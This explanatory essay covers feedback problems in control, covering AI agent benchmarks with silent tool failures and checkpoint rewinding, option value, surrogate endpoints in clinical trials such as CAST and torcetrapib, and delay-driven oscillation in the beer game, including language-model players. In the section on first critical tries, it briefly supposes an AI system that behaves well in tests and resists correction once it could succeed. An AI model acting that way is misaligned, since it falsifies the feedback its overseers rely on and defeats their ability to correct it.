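Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, measured how much silent failures matter. Their benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 software tools. Agents have to find the right tools through a search function and chain at least five of them, for example to get from a customer's name to the status of a refund. In the harder settings, the benchmark replaces some of the necessary tools with one of three kinds of substitute:

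- a tool that returns an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable";
- a tool that silently returns a wrong value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund;
- a working tool that does something similar but different, such as looking up the order instead of the refund.

Blocking always leaves at least one route to the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 51.90% of tasks without blocking, around 30% when a single route was left, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. The drop to 11.36% therefore reflects the length of the detour as well as bad feedback.

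To isolate the effect of feedback, Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools each time and changed only what replaced them. Silent failures gave the lowest accuracy for all four models they tested this way. After a silent failure, agents used the wrong value in a later tool call in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4). They never did this after an explicit error message, although some kept searching for tools that would have needed the missing result. Agents almost never chose the similar but different tools.

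These silent failures still gave the agents a weak signal, since "tuna" cannot be the status of a refund, so they are not hopeless in the sense of partial monitoring. The agents often missed the signal, and a wrong but plausible status would be harder to catch.

Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the experimenters told it to continue exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points. Because the message appeared only after wrong answers, it signaled an error, but it did not show which earlier value was false. The benchmark covers only one domain and uses simulated tools, and newer models may do better.

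### Paying for information

An agent that lacks a signal can often create one. For example, a company can try a product in one town, and a programmer can make a program print a value. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this in the early 1960s under the name dual control. An action can both move the system towards the goal and reveal how the system works, but the best action for one purpose is often not the best for the other.

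Suppose a room is 1 degree too warm, and the agent doesn't know whether turning the dial to the right heats or cools it. Both are equally likely. Each step adds a penalty equal to the square of the remaining error. If the agent leaves the dial alone, it pays 1 per step. If it turns the dial by 0.1, the error becomes 0.9 or 1.1 degrees, and the average penalty is

$$\frac{0.81 + 1.21}{2} = 1.01$$

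A planner that minimises the next penalty therefore leaves the dial alone. So does a planner that looks for the best fixed sequence of turns over 100 steps, because any turn raises the expected penalty. Replanning at every step doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing while the dial stays still, so each new plan is the same as the last. Theory guarantees only that this agent does no worse than the best open-loop plan, which here is to do nothing.

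An agent that accounts for its own future learning turns the dial by 0.1, sees which way the temperature moves, and removes the whole error at the next step. Its total loss over 100 steps is 1.01 instead of 100.

A probe this small is rarely enough. If the thermometer fluctuates by half a degree, the agent learns very little from a turn of 0.1 and has to make a larger turn or collect many readings. Calculating the best mixture of probing and steering is intractable for all but very small problems, so designers rely on approximations such as adding small random disturbances.

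The share of decisions an agent should use for probing depends on how often it can use what it learns. In the hard version of the spam game, the filter should ask about roughly 10,000 of a million emails, or 1%. With ten emails, the same rule gives nearly five, or about half. Someone who makes a decision only once has to learn from a similar case. A pilot in one town is informative only about similar towns, and a test on a copy of a database will miss any problem that depends on real customers using it.

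### Waiting before an irreversible step

It is best to get information about a step that can't be undone before taking it. Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that irreversibility changes the decision even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year.

For example, a government can build a dam worth 100 million dollars, but the dam would destroy a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth 20 million or 160 million, and a survey will show which within a year. Waiting for the survey would reduce the dam's value by 10 million.

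| Decision | If the valley is worth 20 | If the valley is worth 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never build | 20 | 160 | 90 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 90 | 160 | 125 |

Someone who compares only the first two rows builds the dam, because 100 is more than 90. Waiting is worth 25 million more than building, and it would be the best choice unless the delay cost more than 60 million. Economists call this gain from keeping the choice open option value.

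The option value of waiting depends on the signal it brings. Without a survey, the government would know no more in a year than it does now, and waiting would be worth only 90 million. Building now would then be right, even though building would still be irreversible. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example when a tumour grows while a doctor orders more tests.

When two steps are both necessary and only one destroys something, an agent should therefore do the other first. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on software tasks, including one where someone has committed passwords to a project's history and colleagues' unfinished work survives only as fragments that no branch points to. Scrubbing the history first permanently deletes those fragments, so the agent should recover the work before it removes the passwords.

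### What a checkpoint can restore

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint, a state the agent can return to, each time the model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, meaning the text the model works from. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

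Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The advantage was small on short tasks and larger on longer ones. When the same model resumed from 50 failed runs, it rescued 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse when a separate model reviewed each action and blocked unsafe ones than when it could only continue from its current state.

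One run with GPT-5.4 mini shows why returning to an earlier state can work better than trying to repair the damage. The agent had to fix a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote those six files with valid images. Without AgentRewind, the agent made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals and the task failed. Starting over failed 26 times because each attempt lost the finished library repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its library repairs and used the right setting.

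Both halves of the checkpoint matter, and so does the note:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than restoring neither, probably because the agent then works from an outdated description of the files.

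The agent also has to choose how far back to go, so it needs some idea of where things went wrong. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* tested this on synthetic plans. GPT-4o-mini identified the original error in under 1% of cases when it saw only the step with the largest error, and in 50% when it saw about eight connected steps that the method had chosen by how much error they passed on.

AgentRewind can restore only what is in the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or changes in other running systems. It therefore cannot reverse payments, emails or posts on public websites. AgentRewind does not repeat actions from before the checkpoint, because it restores their results from a log. But if the agent sent an email after the checkpoint, the restored agent may send it again unless its note mentions the first one.

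Developers can make some external actions reversible for a while, for example by saving emails as drafts or holding payments until a check has passed. Refunding a payment or apologizing for an email afterwards is less effective, because a refund returns the money but not the lost time, and the recipient has still read the email.

The results also depend on good feedback. The tests showed the agent which requirement it had failed, and Zhuang and colleagues note that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to detect when a run has stalled. In PlanBench-XL, an agent that believed the wrong refund status would have had no reason to go back.

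### Problems with one critical try

Both difficulties can occur in the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that both occur in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In his view, developers have to succeed on the first critical try, the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, because if they fail, nobody will survive to learn from the mistake.

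Yudkowsky argues that although developers can experiment on weaker systems first, the methods that work on those safe systems have to carry over to dangerous ones, which differ in ways that matter. This is covariate shift with much higher stakes, because no expert can demonstrate the right response to a situation that nobody has survived.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. He thought this was easy to confuse with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, which he disagreed with. He expected ordinary research on weaker systems to give a lot of feedback about what works.

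Engineers have rehearsed critical first tries before. Two months before the first Moon landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 km of the surface and returned, which tested nearly everything except the landing itself. The value of such a rehearsal depends on which flaws it can expose. Suppose a project has ten possible fatal flaws, each independently present with a chance of one half. Without rehearsal, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If rehearsals expose eight of the ten and the team fixes those, it succeeds 25% of the time. The project still probably fails, and more rehearsals of the same kind would not help because they cannot expose the other two flaws.

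Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how many dangerous flaws appear only in dangerous systems. Increasing capability in small steps should reduce this number, because each new system differs only slightly from one that people have already tested, and a flaw may first appear in a mild form. But some flaws may have no mild form. For example, a system that would resist correction only once it could succeed might behave well in every test before then. Such a system would be an example of an opponent that falsifies feedback.

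Small steps also help only if developers pause long enough after each one to look for problems and are willing to change course if they find any. As with the dam, a pause has option value only if the test results could change the decision.

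## Misleading signals: surrogate endpoints in medicine

A signal can come early, be easy to measure accurately, and still lead to the wrong correction. Medicine has some of the best-documented cases, because doctors often base treatment on a laboratory value and researchers have sometimes later counted patient deaths.

### Why trials measure something other than survival

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) takes its definition from Robert Temple, a regulator, who describes the outcome that matters as "how a patient feels, functions or survives".

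Surrogates make trials much smaller and shorter. Suppose 3% of patients on the standard treatment die during a trial, and a new drug would cut this by a quarter, to 2.25%. A trial needs about 14,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the drug also shifts blood pressure by half a standard deviation, about 125 patients are enough to detect the shift, possibly within weeks.

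A surrogate endpoint can make a trial smaller but leave unanswered the question patients care about. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial testing whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Measuring symptoms or deaths could have required more than 50,000 men, so the investigators counted cancers found by biopsy, which cut the number needed to about a third. But about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3% will die of one. The drug could therefore reduce positive biopsies without preventing any deaths.

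### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can leave the heart producing extra beats. Patients with such ventricular arrhythmias had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts a plausible mechanism, in which extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation and the heart stops pumping effectively. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths.

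Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed arrhythmias well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Nobody had yet tested whether the drugs reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. In an initial run-in period, patients knowingly took the drugs while a portable recorder counted their extra beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the run-in by the end of March 1989, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the main comparison, which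 randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

The run-in period should have favoured the drugs, since the comparison included only patients whose extra heartbeats they could suppress. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because 56 of 730 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
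|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems, including fainting, new heart attacks and heart failure, were equally common in both groups, so they did not signal the higher risk of death. The investigators could not explain the deaths. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a later review, reports that the deaths have since been attributed to scars and poor blood supply in the damaged hearts.

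Experience outside a randomised trial had not revealed the danger. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the manufacturers' data on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients without any indication of an effect this serious. An individual doctor had even less chance of seeing it. Among doctors who each follow twenty patients like those in the trial for ten months, about half will see at most one death if the patients take the drugs, and about half will see at least one if the patients are untreated. Since people often die after heart attacks, a death on the drug looks like one caused by the disease.

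### What the run-in left out

The run-in also affected what the trial could detect, because it selected relatively healthy people. In *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) followed 318 patients who survived the run-in but did not enter the comparison, mostly because the drugs did not work or caused harm. Of these, 8.5% died or had a cardiac arrest and were revived, compared with 4% of patients on placebo. The excluded patients were older and had weaker hearts, and the difference disappeared when Wyse and colleagues matched them with similar patients on placebo.

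The run-in could also hide harm, because every patient took a drug during it and there was no control group. The investigators changed this design when they continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a second phase that recruited higher-risk patients and compared the drug with a placebo from the first dose. In the first two weeks, which the old design would have included in the run-in, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not get it.

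Another trial shows that researchers can overlook deaths even with a control group. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a test of a similar drug, lorcainide, in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. By week six, 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, and 1 of the 47 on placebo. Among patients with recordings at that point, 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo had severe arrhythmias. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. But the comparison of arrhythmias left out the patients who had died, because they could not be recorded.

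The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guidelines extended the CAST result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied. Trials then excluded patients with those conditions, so there is little direct evidence on whether the extension was right.

### A drug that improved cholesterol

People with low HDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, even when a statin has lowered their LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol between particles in the blood. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) report on 15,067 patients who took either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone.

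After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol was 72.1% higher than at the start and their LDL cholesterol was 24.9% lower. Despite these improvements, their risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher than with a statin alone, and their risk of death was 58% higher (95% confidence interval, 14% to 119%).

Systolic blood pressure also rose by an average of 5.4 mm Hg, which seemed to explain some of the deaths, but patients with larger increases had a lower death rate than those with smaller increases, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and lowered potassium. Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death in patients whose potassium fell by more than the median, but only in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They could not rule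 out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

Torcetrapib improved some markers and worsened others. Nobody knew how these changes together would affect survival, and even in hindsight, the marker that had most obviously worsened did not explain the deaths.

### What a surrogate has to do

It is tempting to accept any marker that predicts the outcome, but the statistician Ross Prentice showed that prediction isn't enough. For Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let $x$ be the treatment a patient gets, $S(t)$ the history of the marker up to time $t$, and $\lambda$ the hazard rate of death. He gives two criteria:

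$$\lambda(t \mid S(t), x) = \lambda(t \mid S(t)), \qquad \lambda(t \mid S(t)) \neq \lambda(t)$$

The second condition is that the marker predicts death. The first, which is much stronger, is that once the marker's history is known, the treatment gives no further information about the risk of death. The marker then captures the treatment's whole effect on that risk, so a treatment that doesn't change the marker can't change the death rate. To show the reverse, that a treatment that changes the marker also changes the death rate, Prentice has to exclude treatments whose effects on the marker cancel out exactly in their effect on average risk.

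Extra beats met the second criterion before CAST began, since they had predicted death in earlier patients. They failed the first, because patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed died 2.4 times as often as patients on placebo, although the criterion implied they would die less often.

Under these criteria, a marker is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A person's smoking history might show whether a campaign against smoking will prevent lung cancer, but it is useless for judging a pill meant to prevent the disease by other means.

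Even a sensible marker can be hard to define. Prentice discusses using cases of "advanced" breast cancer to judge screening programmes sooner than counting deaths would allow. The definition must be broad enough to include almost every tumour that could kill, but narrow enough that a woman with advanced cancer has the same risk of death whether or not she was screened. Broadening the definition helps with the first requirement but may make the second harder to meet.

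Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are not easy to verify, and that they are equivalent to his definition of a surrogate only for yes-or-no endpoints. Checking the first criterion also requires data on deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. The surrogate can therefore replace those data only in trials of later drugs, and a new drug may have an effect that the earlier ones lacked.

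### Four ways to fail

Fleming and DeMets used causal diagrams to show how surrogate endpoints can fail, with arrows from the disease to the surrogate and the true outcome, and from the treatment to whatever it changes.

| Diagram | Causal structure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | The disease causes both the marker and the outcome, but the marker doesn't cause the outcome | A drug can improve the marker without helping the patient |
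| B | The disease does harm by several paths, and the drug affects only the one through the marker | The marker suggests a larger benefit than patients get |
| C | The drug affects a path that bypasses the marker | Researchers can miss a real benefit |
| D | The drug also affects the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease | The drug can do harm that the marker doesn't reflect |

Fleming and DeMets think side effects (D) are usually the most plausible explanation, because they are often unexpected. But they say they can only speculate, since nobody fully understands the mechanisms even in hindsight. Sodium fluoride seems to be an example. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, four years of fluoride raised the mineral density of the lower spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The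 researchers concluded that the new bone was denser but brittle.

A trial in children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose immune cells engulf microbes but can't kill them, shows the opposite error. Doctors hoped that interferon gamma would restore the cells' ability to kill. It had no detectable effect on that ability, yet serious infections fell by 70%. The researchers originally planned to measure only the cells, which would have led them to reject an effective treatment.

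The same marker can be misleading for one treatment and useful for another. In 50 trials of older cholesterol-lowering treatments, mostly from before modern statins, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

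### Why correcting harder can make things worse

The doctors in the arrhythmia trial had a working feedback loop. They gave a drug, counted extra heartbeats, and adjusted the treatment until the count fell. A simple model shows why improving this loop would not have helped.

Suppose a patient's risk of death over a year is 1%, plus 0.2 percentage points for each extra beat per hour. The marker predicts death very well, since untreated patients with 10 extra beats have a risk of 3% and those with none a risk of 1%. Each unit of a drug removes two extra beats, which should lower the risk by 0.4 points, but it also adds 0.7 points by another path. With $M$ extra beats and dose $d$, the risk in per cent is

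$$R = 1 + 0.2M + 0.7d, \qquad M = 10 - 2d$$

so $R = 3 + 0.3d$, and every unit of the drug increases the risk. In a second version the added risk is $0.1d^2$, which is small at low doses and grows quickly. The table shows what happens to a patient with 10 extra beats when the doctor raises the dose to reach a target.

| Target (extra beats per hour) | Dose | Risk predicted from the marker | Actual risk, harm of $0.7d$ | Actual risk, harm of $0.1d^2$ |
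|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no treatment) | 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

In the first version, the closer the doctor brings the marker to normal, the more the treatment harms the patient. Counting extra beats more often or more accurately would only get the patient to the harmful dose more reliably. Patients who start with more extra beats seem to need the drug most, but they also get more of it and so are harmed most.

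The second version is perhaps more worrying, because a trial of a low dose would find a real benefit. The marker is a good guide until the dose reaches 2. Higher doses remove the benefit and then do harm, and the marker does not show where the turning point is.

### Surrogates that held up

Early HIV trials used the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, as a surrogate endpoint, but it was a poor one. In a review of 16 large trials cited by Fleming and DeMets, CD4 counts improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which treatment slowed the progression to AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 in which it did not. A good CD4 result therefore multiplied the odds that a treatment worked by only about 1.2, and the review gives no reason to think that it predicted survival any better.

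Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, turned out to be a much better surrogate endpoint. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets were cautious about it because the new protease inhibitors lowered it a lot, but not for long. Combinations of drugs kept it low for longer. In a 1997 trial by Hammer and colleagues, adding the protease inhibitor indinavir to two older drugs reduced the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%, and deaths from 3.1% to 1.4%. Regulators later approved HIV drugs based on viral load over 24 to 48 weeks. The virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so viral load lies on the main path from treatment to survival, though it doesn't measure side effects.

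Evidence also supports using blood pressure as a marker for some drugs. Fleming and DeMets accept it as a surrogate endpoint for low-dose diuretics, which had reduced strokes and deaths in trials, but not for a new class of drug that might have other effects.

Refusing to use surrogates can also lead to deaths. Suppose a drug would save 3,000 people a year if it works and kill 1,000 a year if it is harmful, and a survival trial takes three years. Waiting for the trial would lead to 9,000 preventable deaths if the drug works, while approving the drug early would cause 3,000 deaths if it is harmful. Early approval saves lives on average if the chance that the drug works is above 25%. But doctors and patients may be reluctant to join a trial of a drug they can already get. If early approval delayed the survival results to ten years, a harmful drug would kill 10,000 people, and the break-even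 chance would rise to about 53%. A good result on a surrogate like viral load can raise the chance that the drug works well above either threshold, whereas a good result on the CD4 count barely changes it.

### Counting deaths as a second loop

In both CAST and the torcetrapib trial, a slower measurement of the true outcome corrected the faster one. Doctors could see a change in extra beats or cholesterol in each patient within weeks or months. The effect on deaths was visible only in a comparison of hundreds or thousands of patients randomly assigned to the drug or a control group.

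A board reviewed major events in the torcetrapib trial every month, separately from the doctors treating the patients. On 1 December 2006, it saw 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other (Pink Sheet, 2006). Pfizer announced the next day that it was ending development. Planned follow-up averaged 4.5 years, according to NEJM Clinician, but the median patient had been in the trial for 550 days when it stopped.

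This second loop is slow, and patients can die before it reveals harm. In CAST, about 37 more people died on encainide and flecainide than would have died on placebo. The trial began only after both drugs were on the market; flecainide had been approved in 1985, four years before the results. Early randomised trials that measure mortality would reveal such harm sooner, but still only after some patients had died.

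### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

Cancer trials often measure whether tumours shrink. Fleming and DeMets cite a combined analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer. Tumours shrank substantially in 23% of those who took fluorouracil with leucovorin and 11% of those who took fluorouracil alone, but overall survival was almost the same.

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) studied 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). They had shown neither for 19 (41%), and 7 still had no results.

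Some of these 19 uses may still have had a benefit, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which can hide an effect on survival. But patients took these drugs for years based on a marker that later trials did not back up.

The confirmation often relies on another surrogate. Between 2013 and 2023, the FDA converted 48 accelerated approvals for cancer into regular ones. According to Liu and colleagues, only 19 of these conversions were based on longer overall survival. Most of the others were based on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which a drug can lengthen without helping patients live longer.

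## Late signals: delay in control, supply chains and economic policy

The death counts in CAST were accurate, but they came after the drugs had killed people. Late information can also do harm when an agent keeps correcting in response to it. Even if every measurement was accurate when taken, the corrections can cause swings larger than the original error.

### Correcting the same error again and again

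Let $x$ be the gap between a shop's stock and its target. Unlike the tilt of the pole, which grew by itself, this gap changes only when the shop corrects it. At each step the shop removes a share $k$ of the gap it sees, but the figure it sees is $d$ steps old:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

Suppose a gap of 1 appears at step 0, and at each step the shop removes 80% of the latest gap it has measured. With no delay, each step leaves a fifth of the gap. With a delay of one step, the shop removes 0.8, but its next figure still shows the full gap, so it removes 0.8 again and the gap becomes $-0.6$. With a delay of two steps, it removes 0.8 three times and the gap becomes $-1.4$.

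| Step | No delay, 80% | Delay 1, 80% | Delay 2, 80% | Delay 2, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.56 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.38 | 2.15 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.22 | −2.33 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −2.69 | 0.02 |

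The same rule works very well with no delay, poorly with a delay of one step, and fails badly with a delay of two. For a delay of $d$ steps, the swings die out only if $k$ is below $2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$.

| Delay in steps ($d$) | Swings grow above | Error dies out fastest at | Error left after each step, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 67% |
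| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 91% |

It makes no difference to the equation whether the news is late or the action takes time to work.

Correcting more often doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the shop's figures are two days old and it corrects half the visible gap once a day. That is stable, since 0.5 is below the limit of 0.62 for a two-step delay. If the shop corrects half the gap twice a day, the delay becomes four steps, the limit falls to 0.35, and the swings grow. An agent that replans more often on equally old information has to make each correction smaller to stay stable.

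If the agent corrects continuously, removing the observed error at a rate $k$ per unit of time with a delay $\tau$, the condition is

$$k\,\tau < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

In a steady oscillation, the rate of change is proportional to minus the value a quarter of a cycle earlier. A rule that corrects in proportion to an error observed a quarter of a cycle ago can therefore keep an oscillation going forever. At this limit of stability, each full cycle lasts four times the delay. For example, if water takes ten seconds to get from the tap to the shower head, the temperature settles only if, each second, the person in the shower corrects less than about 16% of the error they feel. At the limit, the water would swing from too hot to too cold and back every 40 seconds.

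### The beer game

People make this mistake even when they know about the delay. The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that MIT developed to teach management students. Sterman analysed its results in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, first as a working paper (1987) and then in the published version (1989).

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how much to order from the supplier above. Orders and shipments both take time, so beer arrives three to four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 0.50 dollars a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs 1 dollar. The players try to minimise the team's total costs but may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers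 buy four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

The typical team ran out of beer, then ordered far too much and ended up overstocked, though it could have settled into the new level after a short adjustment. Orders and stocks swung with an average period of 21 weeks. The swings grew from stage to stage, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Customer demand rose by four cases, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases, 28 above their starting level.

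Nobody can calculate the optimal play exactly, so Sterman searched for the best settings of a simple ordering rule that used only the information each player had. The teams' costs were on average ten times as high as the costs under that rule. He had records of 48 games but kept only the 11 without serious bookkeeping errors, and the teams in those games probably played slightly better than the rest.

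The rule he fitted to each player's orders is

$$O_t = \max\left(0,\; \hat{L}_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\,P_t)\right)$$

where $\hat{L}_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ is the current stock (negative if there is a backlog), $P_t$ is the beer ordered but not yet received, and $S'$ is a target. $\alpha$ is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The rule explained about 71% of the variation in orders. On average $\beta$ was only 0.34, and just five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter walks past, because the first one hasn't arrived yet.

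One factory player, with $\alpha = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0$, ordered about two thirds of the missing beer three weeks in a row before any of it arrived, raised orders from 4 to 50 cases, and ended up with a stock of 69. That $\alpha$ is above the stability limit for a delay of either two steps (0.62) or three (0.45). The swings stayed finite partly because orders can't be negative. Another factory player, whose distributor's orders also peaked at 50 cases, counted everything on order and closed 35% of the gap each week. That player's orders varied less than the distributor's.

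In Sterman's simulations, the best settings were $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. Full correction is safe once the player counts the orders still on the way.

The players mostly blamed someone else. After the game, most drew customer demand as a large wave, rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing, and some didn't believe the real figures. Many thought they needed better forecasts, but Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores the pipeline from ordering too much. Croson and Donohue (2006) support this in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, where they found that the effect persisted when all the players knew the distribution of demand and the usual operational causes were absent. Sterman doubted that experience alone would teach people much, but Fu and Gonzalez at Carnegie Mellon University found that people improved significantly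 with repeated practice.

### Language models in the beer game

Many language models produce the bullwhip effect even though their training data describes it. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek and GPT models, including GPT-5, played all four supply chain roles in 32 games of 20 rounds per setting, with customer demand drawn at random between 0 and 8. Orders varied more at each stage up the chain, and in every setting the models gave goods on order too little weight compared with goods in stock. Stronger models had lower costs. However, a single stronger model in any role except retailer lowered its own costs but raised the team's. A simple formula that subtracted goods in transit from each order showed no significant bullwhip effect in the same game.

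Showing every model the stocks and backlogs at all four stages made orders steadier and cut costs. For the team of GPT-5 players, total cost fell from 567 to 412.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared teams of models with more than 100 students who had played the same 25-week game. Without special instructions, teams of GPT-5 mini had average costs 33% lower than the students', and teams of the much smaller Qwen-3 4B had average costs 77% lower. Both percentages are approximate because they imply slightly different averages for the students. Costs varied widely between identical runs.

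| Players | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation (standard deviation / average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Orders varied between runs even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the players caused all of the variation. It was small at the retailer and larger further up the chain, and it grew over time.

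Voting made a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi reliable, but when Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B choose each order by majority among 10 or 100 samples, the swings stayed about as large. They attribute this to the samples sharing a bad policy, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring the pipeline. Telling the models how much beer was on its way brought little benefit and often made the swings worse. A cap on spending worked better, reducing costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, because it stopped panic orders.

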